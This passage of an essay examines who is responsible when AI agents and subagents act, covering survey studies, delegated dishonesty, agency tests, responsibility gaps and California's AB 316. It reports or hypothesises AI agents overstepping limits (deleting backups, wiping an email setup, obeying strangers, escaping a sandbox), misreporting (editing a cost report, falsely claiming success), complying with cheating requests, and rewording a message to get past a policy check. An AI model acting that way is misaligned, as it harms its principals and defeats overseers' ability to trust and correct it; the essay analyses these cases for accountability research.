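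The swap also changes both roles at once, so no version of the bank story has two humans. We don't know whether Henry would have scored lower than 82 if he had given the same order to a human hacker. That comparison would come closest to testing whether a second agent's choice weakens the first agent's connection to the outcome, because Henry, his order and the loss would stay the same.

### Adding a developer, or another component

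The fourth study, with about 160 participants, added the AI system's developer. In one version, Henry ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the system could plan attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. The causal ratings were 85.7 for Henry, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI system. In the other version, Henry asked only for money and went out for groceries, and the developer had failed to test the system adequately. The causal ratings were then 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI system and 38.1 for Henry. The developer also got the most blame, at 82.2.

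A developer who neither wanted the theft nor knew about it thus scored at least as high as the system that committed it. This would be hard to explain if people traced the outcome back only to the last free choice. The developer had broken a norm, as Zoe had, and was human.

Carro and Lagnado also compared Henry's rating of 38.1 in the fourth study with his 50.9 in the second, and concluded that the developer's presence lowered Henry's rating but not the AI system's. The comparison is doubtful because the second study's story mentioned Henry's political campaign and the fourth's did not. The first study's story didn't mention the campaign either, and Henry's rating there was 42.2 with no developer in the story. Most of the fall from 50.9 to 38.1 may therefore come from leaving out the campaign.

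In the fifth study, another 160 people read that the AI system had two components: a language model that worked out the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Henry ordered the hacking, people rated him 88.7 as a cause, the language model 51.8 and the tool 56.7. When he asked only for money, they rated him 25, the language model 68.7 and the tool 78.4. The difference between the two components was significant only in the second case, where people rated the tool, which was closer to the theft, as more of a cause.

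Henry's rating of 25 is well below his 42.2 in the first study, so the missing campaign can't explain it. He made the same request and the bank suffered the same losses. The new story mainly described the steps between the request and the losses in more detail, though it also made explicit that the language model had directed the tool to hack the accounts. If more detail about those steps can lower a user's rating this much, the rating is a poor guide to how strongly the theft depended on the request.

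The fourth study contains more direct evidence of this. When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated the likelihood of the losses occurring without him at an average of 58.8 out of 100, compared with 28.7 without the developer and 23.8 without the AI system. By their own estimates, Henry made the least difference of the three, yet they gave the highest rating as a cause to him, the one who had wanted the bank robbed.

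### What a rating can settle

In most of the stories, participants read that Henry's request had triggered the breach. Someone who then gave him a low causal rating was hardly disputing that, and even if everybody had given him zero, the hacking would still have depended on what he typed. Surveys can't establish whether one event caused another unless we require a theory of causation to agree with ordinary usage, as Livengood and Sytsma do. Even then, we would need to know how much of that usage is about blame.

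Ordinary usage matters more to the question of which actions we attribute to people. Whether someone who hires a killer has "killed", or an owner who uses an agent has "sold", depends partly on how speakers use those verbs. But none of these researchers asked whether Henry had hacked the bank, so they didn't measure the attribution that an intermediary's choice seems most likely to defeat.

The ratings are most useful for checking arguments about responsibility that rely on intuition. Philosophers who think Stringer is less to blame because Omar chose freely often rely on the feeling that this is obvious. If similar feelings also depend on irrelevant rules and the number of components in the story, they give less support to a principle about free choice. Grinfeld and colleagues found that people also respond to robustness, which is another reason for caution. None of this refutes the principle,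 since a feeling with several sources can still be correct, but the principle's defenders need an argument that doesn't depend on the feeling alone.

### Letting a machine choose how to cheat

The value of such feelings also depends on whether people have a motive to have them. Someone who wants to profit from a lie may be glad to think that an intermediary told it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines what people do when a machine can work out the dishonest part for them.

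In the first study, 597 people each saw ten rolls of a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had a machine report for them, and how they instructed it made a large difference:

- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of example reports to train the machine on.
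- Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were nearly the same for the roughly half who did. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions spare people the moral discomfort of telling a machine exactly how to cheat. A dial with profit at one end may also have made profit look like a legitimate aim, although the result held when the researchers reworded the labels.

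Whether the intermediary is a machine seems to matter less than whether people can give it vague instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans (p = 0.12). In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85%, a small difference.

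Human intermediaries carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. Many of the people thus resembled an assistant who refuses to flood Nora's cellar, while the models were much closer to a wire.

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so we don't know whether those who used the dial felt less dishonest. Those who chose the training examples could probably predict what the machine would do. When the researchers showed the examples to a separate group, the group's most common prediction was correct for each set. Someone who picked the set in which every report was a six could therefore expect the machine to report many false sixes, and presumably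 wanted the money they would bring. On Blomberg's principle, that person is as much to blame for the false reports as someone who typed them in, whether or not it felt that way.

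## Are AI subagents more like tools or like independent agents?

A subagent is an AI system that does part of a task for a person or another AI system and chooses at least some of the steps itself. It decides much more than the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested, which had little to decide beyond which numbers to report.

Suppose a company rents its computers from a cloud provider for 10,000 euros a month, and a manager asks an AI agent to cut the bill by 20%. The agent passes the technical work to a subagent, which can start and stop machines, manage stored files and edit the monthly cost report.

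The subagent combines a language model with an ordinary program, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes how the two work together. The program sends the model the goal, a description of the current situation and a list of tools. The model sends back text recommending an action, such as a command that lists every machine and how busy it has been. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which recommends the next step. The model has no memory of earlier exchanges, so the program must supply any history the model needs.

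This loop lets the subagent revise its plan. It might try to save 2,000 euros by stopping machines, find that this saves only 1,200, and look for the other 800 elsewhere. When it finishes, it reports to the agent that assigned the work, and that agent reports to the manager.

Suppose the subagent gets the reported bill down to 8,000 euros in one of four ways:

- It runs a script that switches off test machines at night, from a list the manager has approved.
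- It studies the usage records and chooses which idle machines to stop.
- It deletes old backups to save on storage.
- It edits the cost report so that some of the spending no longer counts.

The manager said nothing about backups or the cost report.

| | Who has the last word? | How robust is the link to the request? | Does it match the plan? | What does the manager hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
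| Runs the listed script | The manager, by approving it | High | Yes | Which script ran |
| Stops idle machines | The subagent, on a question left to it | High for the saving, low for any one machine | Yes | Which machines it stopped |
| Deletes backups | The subagent | Low | In the result, but not the method | That the bill fell, but not how |
| Edits the cost report | The subagent | Low | No, because the bill has not fallen | That the bill fell, which is false |

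The saving from stopping idle machines is robust because the subagent would have stopped other machines if these had been busy. The deletion of the backups is less robust, because the subagent would have kept them if it had found 800 euros in savings elsewhere.

The subagent might delete the backups and openly report it to the manager. The report might leave time to recover the files, but it would not make the deletion part of the manager's plan. If the subagent asked first, the manager would decide, and an approved deletion would be as much a part of the plan as the approved script.

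### Rating the whole system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They do not require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's.

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. A system at level 3 does most tasks by itself but relies on its principal for critical decisions, and a system at level 5 needs no oversight at all.
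- **Efficacy** depends on how much the system can change and on where it operates. The same degree of control counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation.
- **Goal complexity** runs from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals and interpreting vague ones.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks the system can handle.

Even whole systems rank differently depending on the dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3 for both when it has tools. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also gets 3 for autonomy, but only 1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game.

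The ratings also depend on how people deploy a system. A subagent has little autonomy if the program around the language model requires the manager to approve every command. If the manager has to approve only deletions, the subagent is closer to level 3. Removing that check too would raise its autonomy further, even though the language model would be the same.

The efficacy scale doesn't fit this subagent well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments a system can affect only through people, and physical environments where it handles tangible objects. Deleting a backup involves neither a human helper nor a tangible object, but it can be irreversible.

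A bigger limitation for attribution is that the ratings describe a system in a particular set-up, and a subagent with one set of ratings could take any of the four courses. A highly autonomous subagent might run the approved script because that is the best option available. The manager can use ratings to decide how closely to supervise the subagent, which is the kind of use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have in mind, but we can't use them afterwards to determine whose decision the deletion was.

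### Would it choose differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt how they choose if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

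- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

Now suppose the experimenters make the left-hand square the likely one, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. It will start going left, and this adaptation makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The approved script is like the rock. If the cloud provider started charging as much for stopped machines as for running ones, the script would keep stopping them. A subagent that read the new price list would leave the machines running and look for savings elsewhere.

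The test gives a less clear answer for systems that do not learn while they work. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They generally treat an AI system that has finished training the same way. The subagent's language model has also finished training, but its choices still change when prices change.

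Whether that counts as adapting depends on how we describe the situation. If the price list is one of the subagent's inputs, the rule that turns inputs into choices has stayed the same, and the subagent is a very complicated thermostat. If the prices are part of how the world responds to the subagent's actions, it has adapted. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly objects that the procedure can find an agent in one version of a causal model but not in another that is essentially the same, and that the procedure is theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes.

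The test is also unreliable for counting agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" picks an action on the critic's advice. The actor only aims to follow that advice, but the test still identifies it as a separate agent. A less detailed model of the same system, which they also consider accurate, contains only one agent. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the test mistakenly treats them as one agent. So we can't use it to decide whether a perfectly loyal subagent is a second agent or an extension of the manager.

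The test is more useful for finding which effects a particular choice responds to. The manager could give copies of the subagent the same task and change one effect at a time. If the subagent still edits the cost report after learning that this leaves the real bill unchanged, but stops once editing no longer lowers the reported figure, it was pursuing the lower figure rather than the saving. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means in much the same way, by cutting the link between them and checking whether the agent still responds to the means.

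We can run a similar experiment with the backups. In one copy of the task, the files are duplicates, and in another they are the company's only payroll records. If the subagent deletes the duplicates but keeps the payroll records, the loss of data depends on its judgement, just as the flood depended on the judgement of Nora's assistant. If it deletes the files in both cases, it is much closer to a wire with respect to the data, even though it is an agent with respect to the bill.

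### Subordinates, instruments and decision-makers

Philosophers were debating the status of self-driving cars and military robots before language models were used as agents. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grades such machines by what they can do. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. More advanced agents also follow rules about how to pursue their goals, and supervised agents do so under an authority who can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can understand criticism of their actions and respond by changing what they do or defending it on principle.

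Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are supervised agents. Because people initiate, supervise and manage what these machines do, he regards them as collaborating with humans who are in charge. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, recounts Nyholm's comparison with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, and is the one responsible.

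This describes the choice of idle machines well, since the subagent pursues the manager's goal within limits and the manager can call it off. It fits the deletion less well, because an authority can stop a subagent only if it finds out in time, and deleting a file may take only a second.

Putting humans in charge of an AI agent doesn't settle which humans are responsible for what it does. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. When a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the Tesla's occupant died, Tesla maintained that the customer is always in control and responsible. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that Nyholm's approach can make developers responsible as well as users, because developers also design and supervise their agents.

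Köhler agrees that these machines are supervised agents, but denies that people act together with them. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that two people go for a walk together only if each intends that *they* walk, their plans fit together, and both know this. A passenger may intend only to use a self-driving car to get home, and the car can drive without any intention about what "we" are doing, so the passenger can supervise the car without collaborating with it.

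Köhler suggests that we use these machines as instruments, the way we use working animals. A police dog pursues goals and obeys its handler, but we can still hold people responsible for what it does. Trainers must prepare the dog properly and warn users about the risks, and handlers must keep it away from bystanders. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5% chance of injuring someone, Köhler sees no moral difference between using one and using the other. By the same reasoning, we should judge the manager by whether it was careful in giving this subagent the power to delete files.

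That seems right about the manager's duty of care, but dogs are a poor model for deciding whether a choice carried out someone's plan. The manager can tell the subagent to delete nothing the company might need, and leave it to work out which files that covers. A subagent can therefore interpret a mandate, misread it or exceed it, much as the friend could when selling a car. This doesn't require shared intentions, since the friend could carry out the owner's plan even while the owner was out of reach on a mountain.

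Calling the subagent an instrument also doesn't settle whose instrument it is. The company that trained the language model influenced how it weighs savings against caution, and may have had priorities that the manager doesn't share. Buckareff's implanted device too had no ends of its own, but it acted for its designer and not for the patient.

Burgess takes nearly the opposite view from Köhler. He reasons that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Someone who throws a ball, for example, does not decide whether the other person catches it. From this he derives the "downstream principle" that whoever receives a request or an offer is responsible for accepting it. He holds agents that can make their own decisions responsible for their choices, but considers systems without that capacity fully determined by their users.

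This sounds like Hart and Honoré's view that a free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain, but "responsible" means less here than in law or morality. Burgess describes a lock as making a choice by proxy, because it accepts some keys and not others. He also holds that an AI agent's owner keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. These claims are compatible if the subagent is responsible only in the sense that it is where the decision was made, and the owner has to answer for that decision.

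Applying the principle step by step gives a strange result. The program comes after the language model in the chain, so on Burgess's account the program is responsible for accepting the model's recommendation to delete the backups, however inappropriate that recommendation is. If the program runs every command it receives, the responsibility falls on the part of the subagent that exercised the least judgement. The principle is more useful for identifying where people could have added a check, such as making the program ask for approval or setting the storage system to refuse the command.

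### What agents do and what they report

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of six AI agents that had their own email accounts, stored files and virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The study was designed to find failures, so it does not measure how often they happen. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models have since overtaken both.

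A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash told it a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then wiped its own email set-up, which the owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

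Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked the wrong person. Asking leaves the final decision to the principal only if the agent knows who its principal is, and the agents in the study often acted as if they didn't. They carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault for the reset and name five candidates: the researcher, Ash, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software that gave Ash unrestricted access, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, but it is easier to answer if we separate the three attributions. The researcher proposed deleting the email, knew that the reset was drastic and approved it twice. If this had been a real attack rather than a test, the researcher would have brought about the reset intentionally and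 would be to blame for it. The owner, the developers and the company may have contributed to the reset by making it possible, but none of them intended it, so they could be at fault only for carelessness.

The agents were also unpredictable, which matters for robustness. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, but when a researcher asked both to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused. Doug later warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and Mira agreed to be more cautious. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. So a manager who knows which model a subagent uses may still be unable to predict how it will respond to a particular request.

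The agents were also inconsistent in how independently they acted. They could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when people told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this. Yet some turned brief requests into background processes that ran indefinitely, and reported success without recognising what they had set up.

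False reports create a further problem because people and other agents rely on them. If the subagent edits the cost report and then claims a 20% saving, the manager may spend the money elsewhere. The agent that delegated the work may repeat the claim without detecting that it is false. The manager then has two matching reports but no evidence that either is true.

Checking what happened requires records that don't depend on the subagent's own account. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log may show which agent made a request without showing which agent gave it the task. Logs can also leave out failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the wording and gets a human's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules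 or got around them.

The same gap could hide what happened to the backups, because a log that shows only the deletion makes it look like routine housekeeping. A complete log showing that the storage system first blocked the subagent, and that the subagent then found another way in, would be good evidence that the subagent went beyond its mandate. Better records needn't slow agents down much, since Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

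### An action that nobody is to blame for

Suppose the records show that the subagent chose to delete the backups and nobody told it to or expected it to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the worry that nobody is responsible in such cases. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. No user, developer or deploying company fully controls what an agent does, so it is hard to blame any one of them.

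The subagent doesn't seem to be a good candidate for blame either. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) calls systems "merely minimal agents" if they can form beliefs, decide and act, but can't be responsible for what they do. A language model can write an apology or a defence of its conduct, but Nyholm also requires a responsible agent to be able to hold its position when criticism is unfair, and Ash did badly at this. After it published some researchers' names without permission, one of them rejected each remedy it offered. Ash went from removing the names to deleting its memories, and finally promised to leave the server. It apologised readily, but apparently had no sense of how much the mistake called for.

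A system can break the attribution of an action to someone else even if the system itself can't be blamed. The manager did not intentionally delete the backups, because deleting them wasn't part of the plan. That would also be true if a software fault had wiped them, but in that case nobody would have deleted them. The subagent selected them for deletion to save money, so the deletion was an action, and the only agent that performed it can't be blamed.

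A gap in responsibility can arise only when the result goes beyond what the people involved intended. In *R v Michael*, the boy who gave the baby the poison was too young to be responsible, but there was no gap because the mother wanted the baby dead. Similarly, a manager who wanted the backups gone, and worded the request so that the subagent would find and delete them, would be fully to blame.

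Himmelreich argues that the gap is smaller than it looks even when the result is unintended. He imagines a commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. Those who believe in the gap say the commander had no control over the bombing and so can't be responsible for it.

Himmelreich sets a demanding standard for control. A commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives a certain order, and in none where the commander doesn't. By this standard, the commander controls whether there is a drone in the region that might bomb someone, but not whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, since it might easily have attacked someone else or nobody.

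He supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. In another case, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue, and both the injured climber and a rescuer die. The leader may not be to blame, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

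On this view, the manager didn't control whether the subagent deleted last year's backups, but did control whether a subagent that could delete files looked for savings. The manager has to answer for that decision, and would be to blame if it was reckless or negligent.

The random killing example makes this reply look stronger than it is. The killer was willing to cause either death, so it hardly matters which one occurred. But the manager's request could have led to many results, most of them harmless, so answering for the risk may only mean explaining why it looked reasonable. If the manager gave the subagent only the access it needed, and the developers tested it properly, there may be nobody to blame for the lost files.

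That isn't unique to AI. A well-trained police dog can also injure someone even though everyone took proper care, and Köhler accepts that in such cases there may be nobody responsible. Himmelreich notes that his own definition of a responsibility gap would cover harm done by animals, and he doubts that gaps are always a moral problem. We can also question the assumption that people are responsible only for what they control. Blomberg's argument about Stringer relied on moral luck, and if we accept moral luck, a reckless manager can be to blame for the loss of the files as well as for risking it.

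Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each take a small risk. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) argues against Nyholm that several people may be involved without obviously collaborating. The manager asked for the saving, an engineer set the storage permissions, one company built the agent and another trained its language model. They may never have communicated, and each may have reasonably assumed that somebody else had made deletion safe. Ordinary people seem untroubled by this, since Carro and Lagnado found that they hold developers responsible even when an AI system plays the leading part, but that finding doesn't establish how much responsibility each of the four should bear.

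*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends developing ways to hold accountable either an AI agent itself or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. That might give the company someone to claim compensation from. But it would not make the subagent a suitable target for blame, because that depends on what the subagent can understand, not on who pays.

### Classifying choices instead of systems

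In a single evening, the same subagent could run the approved script, stop some idle machines, delete the backups and edit the cost report. If we classified it as a tool, we would be inclined to say, wrongly, that the manager had falsified the report through it. But classifying it as an independent agent would incline us to deny that the manager had cut the bill by having idle machines stopped, even though the manager asked for exactly that. A classification somewhere between the two would not avoid both mistakes.

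Classifying each choice separately, rather than the subagent as a whole, avoids these problems. When the subagent runs the script, it works as a tool, because the manager has already decided what to do. When it chooses idle machines, it acts as a delegate, using discretion the manager gave it. When it deletes the backups, it still serves the manager's goal, but by a method the manager did not authorize. When it edits the report, it abandons the goal and pursues the number that was supposed to measure it.

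A subagent may take thousands of steps, too many for anyone to examine, but most of them, such as listing machines or reading prices, raise no question about attribution. We need to examine only the choices that led to the outcome we care about, which we can do if someone recorded them.

It can also be unclear what counts as one choice. The same command may be described as "reducing storage costs", which falls within the request, or as "destroying the only payroll records", which does not. The friend's lie about the mileage raised the same problem without any AI, and the same answer works here. The manager had storage costs reduced but did not intentionally have the payroll records destroyed.

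Facts about the system as a whole still affect what the manager should have foreseen. Giving deletion rights to a subagent that has already destroyed needed files is much harder to excuse than giving them to one with a good record, even if both subagents then delete the same backups for the same reason.

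## Does an AI system's autonomy shield its user or developer in law?

Suppose the backups that the subagent deleted belonged to a customer, who sues the manager's company for the cost of recreating them. Nobody at the company requested or knew about the deletion, so the company might reply that the subagent acted on its own. The company would then be arguing that the subagent's choice was a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that broke the causal link between the company and the loss.

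The doctrine probably wouldn't help the company much, because a subagent that can't be responsible looks more like the five-year-old who fed poison to the baby than like Kennedy's customer. California has gone further and barred the argument by statute.

### What California took away and what it left

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the state's Assembly passed the final version of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to 0. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

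In the customer's suit, the rule would cover the company that trained the language model, the company that built the agent and the manager's company. It would apply equally no matter how independently the subagent worked, because the section defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and sets no threshold.

The section leaves defendants free to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that another person or entity was also at fault. Legislators added this clarification in September 2025, as California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might otherwise exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The manager's company could therefore still use three of these four arguments:

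| The company's argument | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| The subagent chose to delete the files, so we did not cause the loss | No |
| The files were already corrupt, so the deletion cost the customer nothing | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected a subagent to get past the storage system's block | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| An outsider tricked the subagent into deleting them | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

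A company could use an argument about foreseeability to revive part of the barred defence. The more independently a subagent works, the harder it is to predict its particular choices, so the company could offer the subagent's autonomy as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The section doesn't specify when such evidence amounts to the barred defence, so courts will have to decide.

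For the backups, the argument looks weak either way. Negligence usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen harm of that general kind, not exactly how it would happen, and losing files is an obvious risk of letting any system delete them. If the subagent had instead robbed a bank to find the missing 800 euros, the company would have had a better argument a few years ago than it has now, because each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

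A defendant might also try to name the subagent itself as the other "entity" at fault. A court would presumably reject this as the same barred defence, at least while the law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons.

A defendant who loses this defence can still win the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. In a negligence suit, the customer would have to show that the company was careless, perhaps by giving the subagent deletion rights it didn't need. If everyone took reasonable care, the customer may recover nothing, so a gap in responsibility can remain even in California.

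The section forbids a defendant to rely on the claim that AI systems can act autonomously, whether or not that is true. The manager's company may have to pay for the backups even though nobody there deleted them.

### The airline and its chatbot

The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and its only example of an attempt was Canadian. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued that Moffatt should have followed a link from the chatbot to the correct policy. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

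The committee's analysis, relying on a news report, says Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The passage of the decision quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that those were the tribunal's words. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but had not explained why. The tribunal inferred that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

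The airline's argument would also have failed if the chatbot had been a human employee, since companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. *Moffatt* is therefore weak evidence on whether a machine's autonomy could ever excuse its owner. The chatbot also had little autonomy, since it only misstated a policy, and apparently nobody gave evidence about how it worked. The tribunal handles small claims, and courts don't have to follow its decisions.

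According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a misleading representation "through the chatbot", and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. On this description, the tribunal attributed the statement itself to Air Canada, as well as a duty to pay, much as Ludwig attributes a spokesperson's announcement to the group that appointed the spokesperson.

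That works because a company can inform a customer through an intermediary. It doesn't follow that a company deletes whatever its subagent deletes. The tribunal also didn't have to find that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead Moffatt, because negligence was enough for liability.

### Contracts that nobody read

A subagent can also commit its user to a contract. Suppose it finds cheaper storage and negotiates a two-year contract with the provider's own AI agent, and no human at either company reads the terms. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states, allows contracts to be formed this way in its section on automated transactions. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

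Under West Virginia's version of the rule, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when the person does something they are free to refuse, knowing or having reason to know that it will make the electronic agent complete the deal. The rule's requirements of freedom and knowledge apply only to the person, not to the electronic agent.

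The company therefore can't escape the storage contract just because nobody looked at it. But the rule provides only that a contract "may be formed" this way, so it doesn't make every deal binding. If the manager had authorised only month-to-month spending, the company could still dispute the subagent's authority to commit it for two years, as the car's owner might dispute a sale at 4,500 euros. A separate section of the Act covers attributing electronic records and signatures to people. Proskauer still treats the enforceability of deals an AI tool makes for its user as a foundational question.

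Even if the contract binds the company, the manager may not have intended to agree to a two-year term and may have learned of it only from the first invoice.

### When acting alone is the accusation

Some plaintiffs now emphasise the autonomy of AI systems. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's unfair competition law. They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. They also allege that agents from these companies gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

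These are allegations, and the organisations want an injunction, not damages. But the organisations present the agents' acting "without human intervention" as part of what the companies did wrong. This resembles Himmelreich's point about the commander and the drone. A developer controls whether it runs agents that could escape, though it may not control which website an escaped agent attacks.

Regulators can take the same approach without a lawsuit. Lansing (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. The order restricts how the company may use its cars, regardless of who counts as the driver.

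Product liability is another way to avoid the question of who acted. According to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling, a federal judge in a case about Character.AI's chatbots accepted that AI systems can be products in law and that a plaintiff can connect their design to real harm. If a subagent is a product, its deletion of a customer's files may be evidence of a defective design. The law firm Jones Walker notes that courts can apply existing doctrines to harm involving an AI system without first deciding whether the system is conscious or a legal person.

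Developers also have defences that don't depend on the AI having acted on its own. A woman suing OpenAI in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. A law like California's would still let OpenAI argue that it could not have known the gunman's plans.

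### Liability for what nobody intended

AB 316 removes one argument from lawsuits that people could already bring. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A third party might be a business that never agreed to deal with the developer but whose systems an escaped agent hacks.

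The draft thus singles out the cases in which the action is hardest to attribute to the developer, which would be liable for something it hadn't done intentionally. Much would depend on whether a developer could avoid liability by proving that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The draft is not law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text. They intend it as a minimum, so states could keep or adopt stronger rules.

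Other legislators have similar aims. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want makers and users to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The European Union, by contrast, has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, though Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents.

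### Should autonomy make any difference to who pays?

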